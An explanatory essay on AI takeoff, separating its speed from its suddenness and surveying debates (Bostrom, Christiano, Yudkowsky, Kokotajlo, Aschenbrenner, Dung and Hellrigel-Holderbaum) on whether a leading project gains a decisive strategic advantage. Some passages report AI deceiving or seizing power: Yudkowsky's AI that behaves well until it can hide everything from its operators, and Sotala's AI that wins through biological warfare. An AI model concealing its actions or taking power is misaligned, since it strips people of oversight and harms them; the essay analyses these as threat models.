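# Discrete and gradual AI takeoff: how the speed of capability gain decides which projects matter

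## What AI takeoff is, and how speed differs from suddenness

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond human ability in almost all areas. The idea goes back at least to 1959, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Researchers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. In a passage quoted in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Good also guessed that no machine would be really useful until it was near a critical size. In that case, he thought, the world would go from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones in a very short time.

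Good guessed both that the transition would be short and that nothing nearly as useful would come before it. Either could be true without the other, but later writers have often used "fast" and "slow" to cover both.

### How long, and by what path

Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Suddenness is how much capability jumps from one system to the next. In a discrete takeoff, the decisive capability arrives in a jump, with nothing nearly as strong in use beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, people widely use slightly weaker systems first, even if the systems follow one another quickly.

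Some of the confusion goes back to *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a "fast" takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with a "slow" one, a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. That is mostly a contrast between discrete and gradual takeoff. The blogger Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objected that readers will naturally take "slow" to mean "long". He also weakly suspected that gradual takeoff is faster, because AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas in a discrete takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. His argument supports the earlier arrival of very strong AI more than it supports a shorter transition once human-level AI exists.

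Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a clearer example in the discussion under Raemon's post. In his hypothetical, scaling up a known method works all the way to superintelligence. The first AI that transforms the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Capability rises gradually, since models of intermediate size have intermediate abilities. But the second training run is only about 3.3 times as large as the first, and Greenblatt put the two events a year apart. The DeepMind plan cites an estimate that the compute (computing hardware and running time) behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from the first size to the second in roughly ten months.

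All four combinations of speed and suddenness are possible:

| | Takeoff lasts months or less | Takeoff lasts years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Each system is a little better than the last, and a new one comes into use every few weeks | Weaker systems spread through the economy for years before much stronger ones appear |
| Discrete | One project finds a missing insight, and its system goes from little use to far beyond human ability within days | AI stays near human level for years, until one new method carries a single project far past it |

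People most easily overlook the possibility of a takeoff that is gradual but takes only months. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

Speed and suddenness are logically separate, but not entirely so in practice. Companies need time to buy a system, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. If a better one appears every few weeks, most of the world may never adopt the intermediate ones, so progress that seemed gradual to developers will seem sudden to everyone else. Greenblatt expected speed and suddenness to go together for roughly this reason. With a very short takeoff, he would expect no large economic effects until AI was already much smarter.

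Whether progress is sudden also depends on whether it is measured against research inputs or calendar time. The DeepMind plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It does not assume that they improve smoothly over time. If AI automates AI research, research effort rises sharply, and the plan sees a significant chance of "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time", even though progress per unit of effort would still be smooth. That smoothness helps a developer somewhat, because it can test its safety methods on slightly weaker systems first, and because AI can speed up the safety work too. It helps a government or a rival without access to the same systems much less, since they have only calendar time in which to respond.

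### Where writers draw the line

The best-known speed classes come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace summarised them in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on the book. Bostrom classifies a takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, used nearly the same start and end points but set different boundaries between the classes. Christiano instead proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes this test alongside Bostrom's classes.

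| | What it measures | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days | Months or years | Decades or centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Time from near human-level AI to AI far beyond us in almost all areas | Days, weeks or months | No such class | Years or decades |
| Christiano | Growth of world output | No four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | No such class | A four-year doubling comes first |

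Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, since 2^(1/4) is about 1.19. At 3 percent a year, a common figure for the world economy now, doubling takes about 23 years. "Slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore means that the economy grows about six times as fast as today's, and then even faster.

The same takeoff can count as fast or slow depending on the definition. Suppose AI somewhat below human level doubles world output between 2031 and 2035. Human-level AI arrives in 2036, AI far beyond human ability follows six months later, and the first one-year doubling of output comes after that. By Christiano's test this takeoff is slow, because the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call six months fast, and Bostrom would call it moderate. The classifications differ mainly because Bostrom measures from the arrival of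 human-level AI, while Christiano's test depends largely on economic growth in the years before.

The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might improve steadily for years but hardly show up in world output until just before it transforms everything. Christiano replied with a small model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Tripling every year is therefore close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

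Now suppose AI output grows fivefold a year in the same model. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only a third of human output. Total output has risen by only about a third over the previous four years, leaving ordinary growth aside, so this takeoff fails the test for "slow" even though AI output followed a smooth curve throughout.

Christiano added that he had once put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 30 percent and would now put it at 40 to 50 percent, with almost all of that in worlds close to the boundary. His probability for very abrupt scenarios had kept falling, to under 10 percent. So he had moved towards "fast" and away from "sudden" at the same time, which is hard to express with a single pair of words.

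Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of human-level AI and found that much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions, but that a good deal remains among people who use the same definitions and have the same information.

### The trouble with output as a measure

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, objects to the economic test itself. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Economic output starts to accelerate some time after one set of AI capabilities arrives, and the point of no return comes some time after another set. He sees no good reason to expect the two events to coincide, and thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

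One of his reasons is that the skills that win a political or military contest might be easier to develop than the skills that speed up a whole economy. New capabilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it cheap as a strategist. Faster growth requires new products, factories and supply chains, which take years to build, while a seizure of power may take less time. Projects may also hoard discoveries for their own use instead of publishing or selling them. If rival superpowers hoard their best AI, output stays flat because nobody outside can buy the technology, and nobody can tell from growth figures how strong it is.

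One of his scenarios shows how badly Christiano's test could mislead. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and, together with a leading company, builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes. But it is too expensive to change the economy much at first, and shortages of compute and leftover restrictions slow its later economic impact. World output therefore doubles in four years before it doubles in one. The test classes this takeoff as slow, although most people had no warning.

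Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions just before the point of no return. By then, small failures have already served as warnings, many people are worried, the AI systems in use differ from one another, progress is spread across several projects, and the world has become strange. He concedes that this is hard to measure. He also reports that Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano's reason was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier ones, so companies can use each version in the months or years before a substantially better one exists.

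That reply is convincing when developers sell what they build, but much less so when they keep it to themselves, because a short development cycle doesn't raise output if the product is never released. Christiano's test is still a fair measure of how much the wider economy has changed before the most extreme growth begins, but it is a poor guide to who holds power at that point.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, people see physical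 signs earlier, but the whole change still takes only years. Cotra says AI's cognitive abilities would rise smoothly throughout, but that physical technology better illustrates how the takeoff will feel to people outside the AI companies.

### Leads, and where they might end

Several projects will probably be under way when a takeoff begins. The frontrunner is the most advanced, and a follower is any project behind it. The frontrunner has both a time lead and a capability lead over each follower. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the frontrunner's current level. The capability lead is how much better the frontrunner's systems are than the follower's at the same moment.

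When the pace of progress changes, a project's lead in ability can change even if its lead in time does not. Suppose a follower repeats the frontrunner's path exactly six months later. If systems double in ability every six months, the frontrunner's are always twice as good as the follower's. If they improve a hundredfold every six months, the frontrunner's are a hundred times as good, though the time lead is still six months. In Cotra's version, a six-month lead in AI might amount to a lead of centuries in military technology.

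A lead of that size could give the project that holds it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gives his definition as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project might have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

Using a decisive strategic advantage could produce a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that arises without a conqueror,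 and so without a decisive strategic advantage, for instance if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values or if a self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several actors have AI of comparable strength. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff makes this more likely, because commercial developers would license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. In a fast takeoff, competitors may not have enough time.

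How long a takeoff lasts and whether it comes in a jump both affect whether one project can overtake all the others, whether the rest of the world can react in time, and how useful it is to keep discoveries secret or to act early.

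## The argument that a fast takeoff lets one project overtake the rest

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, made the best-known case that a single AI project could leave all the others behind. In one chapter he estimates how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence, and in the next he works out what that speed would do to the gap between competing projects. His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

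1. Once AI reaches human level, it will probably become superintelligent within a few years at most, and perhaps within days.
2. The frontrunner will be months or years ahead of its nearest follower, as leaders in strategically important technologies usually have been.
3. The follower cannot close that gap during the takeoff by copying the frontrunner, stealing from it or stopping it.
4. When the frontrunner has superintelligence, its system will be so much better than anything its rivals have that it outweighs all their other resources.
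5. The frontrunner therefore gains a decisive strategic advantage.

In these two chapters, Bostrom argues mainly for premise 1 and much less for premise 4, which is the premise most of his critics dispute.

### Why he expected a short takeoff

How fast a system improves depends on how much design effort goes into it and how hard it is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise sharply around human level, as a promising project attracted money and researchers, and he thought the difficulty might fall at the same time. If a project had been missing one key insight, finding it could take the system past human level. If the program ran on an ordinary computer, the project could buy thousands of times more hardware for a million dollars. A system that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

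Some of this argument now looks weaker. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why a system that can read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers did train large language models on much of the public web while the models were still far weaker than people, so most of that boost has already happened. A boost from cheap hardware also looks doubtful. Bostrom noted that the first human-level system might need expensive supercomputers, which its owners could not easily multiply, and this was one of his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff. A missing insight could still turn up, but according to another comment in the same discussion, one could say the same of any unfinished technology, and it seldom happens on a large scale.

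To support premise 2, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century weapons and space technologies and found that the leading country was roughly one month to five years ahead of the next. He argued for premise 3 more tentatively. Followers normally gain from imitating the leader, but one that falls too far behind may lack the technology that the leader's latest ideas depend on. An AI system also has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. Even a rival that can watch the frontrunner closely may need many months to switch to a better approach.

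A reader in Katja Grace's discussion group on the book doubted the last point, since anyone with access to the frontrunner's code could run it. Another reader replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might be written for different computing resources. Such delays would be decisive in a takeoff of a few weeks but would matter much less in one lasting several years.

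### A six-month lead in three takeoffs

Suppose the frontrunner reaches human-level AI six months before its follower, and the follower then goes through the same stages at the same pace. How far the follower falls behind in capability depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

| Length of takeoff | When the frontrunner finishes | Where the follower is at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Month 1 | Five months away from starting |
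| Eighteen months | Month 18 | Twelve months in, with six to go |
| Ten years | Month 120 | Nine and a half years in, with six months to go |

In the one-month case, the frontrunner completes its takeoff before any other project begins one. Bostrom thought it highly unlikely that two projects would be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thought a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several at once, and that a slow one would very probably involve several.

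Two projects' takeoffs can overlap, though, and the projects can still finish far apart. Bostrom attributes this to what he calls the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's. Beyond that point, every gain in ability also adds to the effort going into the next gain, so progress can speed up sharply. He compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them grows once the first passes the top and starts down.

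*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google's employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, making its search engine 10 percent faster to use saves 0.05 percent of their time. Google then makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast as before, a gain too small to notice. Google would reach crossover if its products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and planned their meals, so that making all those products 10 percent better made the employees nearly 10 percent more productive.

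In Bostrom's own example, the takeoff lasts a year and the frontrunner again leads by six months. A project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. When the frontrunner finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the frontrunner would have a decisive strategic advantage, although the takeoff is not fast by his definition and the two takeoffs overlap for six months.

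The outcome in this example depends on whether the lead is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence, which can be much shorter than the whole takeoff. If the crossover always comes three-quarters of the way through, an eighteen-month takeoff reaches it after thirteen and a half months. The follower is twelve months in when the frontrunner finishes, so it has not quite reached the crossover. In the ten-year takeoff, the crossover comes after seven and a half years, and the follower passed it two years before the frontrunner finished. The follower is still six months behind, but it has been improving itself for those two years and may be able to defend itself.

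The example assumes that a project can reach the crossover. In a comment on the chapter, Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. She also thought that Bostrom's argument for premise 1 fails, and that its most controversial step is the claim that fast progress at human level must either become explosive or bring the crossover close. According to another comment in her group, promising projects routinely attract more money and people without growing to the point where they supply most of their own inputs. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort the crossover would take, so his argument cannot show that AI would be an exception.

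### Would weaker systems already have changed the world?

People were arguing about this before Bostrom's book. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to develop like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and each invention helping with the next. Yudkowsky thought that one system might improve itself very quickly.

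Christiano later gave a different argument for the gradual view. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build that version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The strongest system would therefore appear in a world that its predecessors had already transformed, where other companies and armies had systems nearly as good.

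Christiano added a commercial reason. If a project can raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on one that only transformed the economy, for the sake of six months of enormous profits. He is mainly denying premise 4. The frontrunner may well have a superintelligence, and may have got it quickly, but its rivals will be more capable than today's.

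Yudkowsky answered him in an online exchange in 2021. He agreed that weaker systems would come first and that people could later recognise them as forerunners. But he denied that a system with 95 percent of the ideas must have 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

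Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting AI to be like this. One is that some abilities are of little use until they are complete. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. The system just below that threshold might show its operators nothing but good behaviour, and the one above it could follow within hours. Another is that laws and bureaucracies hold back the economic effects of weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes so much longer. He therefore thought world output might stay close to its usual path until the decisive system arrived.

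Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano had already argued that this is a poor guide to AI, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every system as useful as they can. He argued that if general intelligence is valuable, developers will build it in as early as possible, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky agreed that it might well appear in weak form first. He replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that nothing guarantees years of profitable use between the weak form and the strong one.

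In that exchange, Christiano pictured AI becoming steadily more useful until it contributed as much to research as people do. He estimated that AI would then take about a year to become twice as useful again, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to him to require weeks or less. He could not see why AI would stay behind human researchers until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He also expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by then, leaving few large improvements for one laboratory to find alone. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

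AI systems well short of superintelligence already speed up programming and mathematics, as Christiano's view predicts. This isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky, because he also expected impressive forerunners and his claim is about the size of the last step. His point about bureaucracy is weaker, at least as a defence of premise 4. Regulators can keep a product off the market, but they don't usually stop its developer from using it to protect its own computers, or a government from giving it to its army. For the frontrunner to overwhelm its rivals, their nearly equal systems would have to be useless for defence as well as unprofitable. Slow approvals could not make them useless for defence, though Yudkowsky's thresholds could.

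### How large the gap would have to be

In a 2014 guest note for Grace's reading group, Christiano gave a rough estimate for premise 4. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technological advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the advantage is big enough to make up for the group's small size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

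A billion dollars' worth of work, multiplied by 10,000, is worth $10 trillion. World output at the time was roughly $80 trillion a year, so the project would produce about a ninth of the new total. To match the rest of the world, it would need a gain of about 80,000-fold. When a reader objected that 10,000-fold was too demanding, Christiano pointed out that even this gain would leave the project with a modest share of output, and that with a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

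The required gain could change a great deal with the size of the project and the productivity of the rest of the world. A project that starts with $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold gain to produce the same $10 trillion, so the calculation is much less reassuring about a very large company or a government than about the small team Christiano had in mind. If weaker AI has already made the rest of the world ten times as productive, the project needs ten times the gain, which is how Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions affects the calculation.

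The reader who objected, diegocaleiro, also questioned whether share of output is the right measure. A project might need to control only the right small part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might steal wealth faster than the world economy created it. Or it might take over an existing institution, for example by standing in for the parts of a company that exist only as signatures, accounts and online records. Kokotajlo, in a later comment, suggested that an AI could advise one side on strategy in a war between human factions, and somehow be in charge when the fighting ended. In all these cases the project uses other people's resources, so its own output is a poor measure of its power.

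Christiano was not convinced that a project could overtake the rest by theft. Theft works only if AI is better at stealing than the rest of the world is at preventing it, and to him AI looked better suited to productive work than to conflict. He thought a firm that dominated the economy would be much more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

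He took more seriously the possibility that the value of particular resources might change abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what mattered, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. He thought this was not too likely, and less likely the better people anticipated it. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would probably lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he disagreed about how likely such a change was.

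In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala argued that an AI could gain a decisive advantage without a fast takeoff if it had an offensive ability that beat the corresponding defence. His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare but only moderately good at logistics and production. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one such field might be enough, and how far or how fast AI can improve itself matters much less.

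Sotala added that this is harder for an AI that depends on power stations run by people, because it cannot safely destroy those people until it can run the stations itself. The AI's goals also matter, since one that cares about the humans now living would have to find a less destructive method, which may take more skill. His argument reduces the capability that premise 4 requires, but it does so for every project. If one dangerous ability is enough, a follower that specialises in it could acquire it before the frontrunner does, and a lead in general capability would matter less than Bostrom assumed.

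### A rival one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that a superintelligence would not be up against today's armies and companies, although much of the fast-takeoff argument's appeal comes from imagining that it would. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might well give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a rival whose AI is at level 15, but not necessarily over a rival at level 29. There may be no level at which an AI can defeat those at every lower level, including the one just below it.

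This also denies premise 4, and it doesn't depend on weaker AI having transformed the economy. The rival only needs to have the previous system and be able to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends largely on having many weapons such as drones, which even a very clever AI may be unable to produce quickly while robotics lags behind. They also give reasons to doubt that leads will grow so large. If more compute and data bring diminishing gains, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also catch up faster by training on the outputs of the leader's models.

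Many influential people in AI nonetheless believe something close to Bostrom's conclusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and describes it as the view that once AI systems take over AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. The paper cites an Anthropic pitch deck that said the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", though a company raising money has a reason to make that claim. Automating research also doesn't by itself guarantee a growing lead, because if each new advance is much harder than the last, a follower can gain on the leader even when both use AI to do the research.

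Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He thought the leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it.

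He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when, by his estimate, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The two armies were of similar size, and the Iraqis had had time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The Gulf War example is stronger evidence that a lead of years would be decisive than that a lead of months would be. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, or somewhat more than ten years of progress per year. At ten years per year, a lead of two or three years amounts to 20 to 30 years of technology, the same as the gap in the Gulf War, while a six-month lead amounts to about five. For a six-month lead to produce the Gulf War gap, military technology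 would have to advance 40 to 60 years in one year. Aschenbrenner's case that a lead of months would be enough therefore depends on the possibility that the first superintelligent systems could win almost by themselves, for example by using hacking to shut down an opponent's forces before anyone has built new weapons.

His dispute with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is partly about how many levels of capability fit into a lead. If each level takes six months, a six-month lead is one level, and the objection applies in full. If each level takes twelve days, the same lead is fifteen levels, and the frontrunner is at level 30 while its rival is at 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI which keeps finding more efficient algorithms could create a gap that large, provided the gains don't shrink at each step. They regard this as an open question.

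Both sides agree that premise 3 does not hold at present. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that the fifth is needed to stop the best-resourced states. A state that steals the trained model immediately removes most of the lead, if it has the skill and computers to use it. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories and steal an automated AI researcher, which China could use to start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps a faster one if it were less cautious. He saw this as a reason to improve security quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the companies can do so soon enough, and they expect rivals who see themselves falling behind to consider sabotage as well.

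In their last objection, they accept that an intelligence explosion is likely but question who would benefit. A state has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls its AI, and very rapid, hurried development makes losing control more likely. A government therefore has strong reason to doubt that winning the race would leave it in charge. The objection is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because he included a single dominant AI among the possible rulers of the world.

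## What happens to a lead when everyone speeds up

Bostrom thought that several projects would very probably go through a slow takeoff together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one of them could still overtake the rest. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects improving side by side and no sudden jumps, but still put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more. A few months later he found a mistake in a key step, and in 2021 he published a retraction.

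### The original argument

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, though no state ever had one over all its rivals. If progress runs ten times faster, three years should bring as much new technology as 30 years did then. If it runs 100 times faster, a lead of under four months should be enough. He thought leads of that length were fairly common among technology projects.

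In *AI 2027*, a later scenario with Kokotajlo as lead author, the other companies are three to nine months behind a fictional frontrunner. A nine-month lead would be worth 30 years of industrial-era progress only if the pace were 40 times as fast, and a three-month lead only if it were 120 times as fast.

People often told Kokotajlo that a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which projects discover ideas and choose whether to hoard each one. Every project can use an idea unless its discoverer hoards it, in which case the others have to find it independently. Each project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use.

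Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the frontrunner hoards 100 more while a follower hoards 10. The frontrunner can use 1,100 ideas and the follower 1,010, so the frontrunner progresses about 9 percent faster. The other projects together may discover far more than the frontrunner does, but none of them can use as many ideas. If every project keeps hoarding what it finds, the frontrunner's lead over each of the others grows, although it never innovates faster than all of them combined.

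Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff, using public research while keeping their own secret and living on money from investors or governments. In his example, the frontrunner starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But he assumed progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as in that era, which makes six months like 5 to 50 years. It would be like 30 years or more only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

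### The mistake

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in ideas, meaning the number of ideas the frontrunner has and the follower lacks, with a lead in time. His toy model showed that the lead in ideas tends to grow, but his argument needed a time lead of a certain length.

He compared two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If each car speeds up by 2 metres per second every second, the first is 9 metres ahead when the second sets off. Seven seconds later it is 51 metres ahead. The distance has grown more than fivefold, but the first car is still three seconds ahead.

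Real projects also use discoveries that are available to everyone. Kokotajlo supposed that the frontrunner makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public sources. This is like nine-tenths of the first car's acceleration coming from a wind that blows equally on both cars. The wind speeds up both cars without widening the gap between them, so the second car needs less and less time to cover it. A gap of 50 metres takes five seconds to cover at 10 metres per second, but one second at 50.

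The same thing happens with ideas. Suppose for simplicity that both projects gain ideas at the same pace, 10 a year, and that the frontrunner has a hoard of 30 that the follower lacks. The follower is three years behind. Then the pace rises tenfold:

| | Ideas gained per year | Frontrunner's hoard | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 10 | 30 | 3 years |
| After it, if all the new ideas are public | 100 | 30 | 0.3 years |
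| After it, if all the new ideas are private and the follower stays three years behind | 100 | 300 | 3 years |
| A 30-year lead at the old pace | 10 | 300 | 30 years |

A three-year lead at the new pace requires hoarding 300 ideas, as many as a 30-year lead at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that if the frontrunner produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. When a commenter suggested that his main claim still held, he agreed that a gradual takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to stay far ahead.

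*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows the same effect in a formal model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. The follower starts six months behind, and available compute doubles every six months even during the pause. If the follower broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it waited until month 24, it would need only 5.74 months. The capability gap is the same in both cases, but by month 24 the follower has 16 times as much compute to close it with.

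### Whether power depends on time or on ideas

A reader of the retraction asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe", and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that the advantage comes from a time lead, but also that the lead needed gets shorter as progress speeds up. He thought there was probably a better model based on ideas. He added that data showing the number of years needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year would be strong confirmation.

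His two assumptions together already make power depend on ideas. If a project needs 30 years at 10 ideas a year, three years at 100 or 0.3 years at 1,000, it needs 300 ideas every time. A speed-up that comes entirely from public discoveries then doesn't weaken the frontrunner, which still has its 30 private ideas. But it doesn't help either, because the frontrunner still has to find 270 more and keep them secret. The time this takes depends on the general pace and on how much of the frontrunner's progress is private:

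| Private share of the frontrunner's new ideas | Time to find 270 at 100 ideas a year | Time to find 270 at 1,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30 percent | 9 years | 11 months |
| 100 percent | 2.7 years | 3 months |

These times are the shortest possible, because they assume that nothing leaks and that the follower makes no private discoveries. In a three-year takeoff, a frontrunner with a private share of 10 percent cannot succeed at ten times the old pace but could narrowly succeed at 100 times. The mistake therefore weakens Kokotajlo's argument much more at the lower end of his range of speeds than at the upper end.

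A large lead in ideas may be useless if it doesn't last long enough. At 1,000 ideas a year, a project with 300 private ideas is less than four months ahead. If it needs a year to turn them into weapons, the follower will have the same ideas long before the weapons are ready. If it can use them at once, for example in a cyberattack, that may be enough time. So the time lead matters most where the frontrunner has to build things, unless AI speeds up the building too.

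Ideas also differ in which capabilities they improve. Another commenter argued that the easiest discoveries in any field come first, so a capability improves quickly at first and then levels off. Different projects would be strong in different fields at different times, and one might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. Kokotajlo partly agreed but thought, without being sure, that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, these bursts might average out and leave the projects about equal overall.

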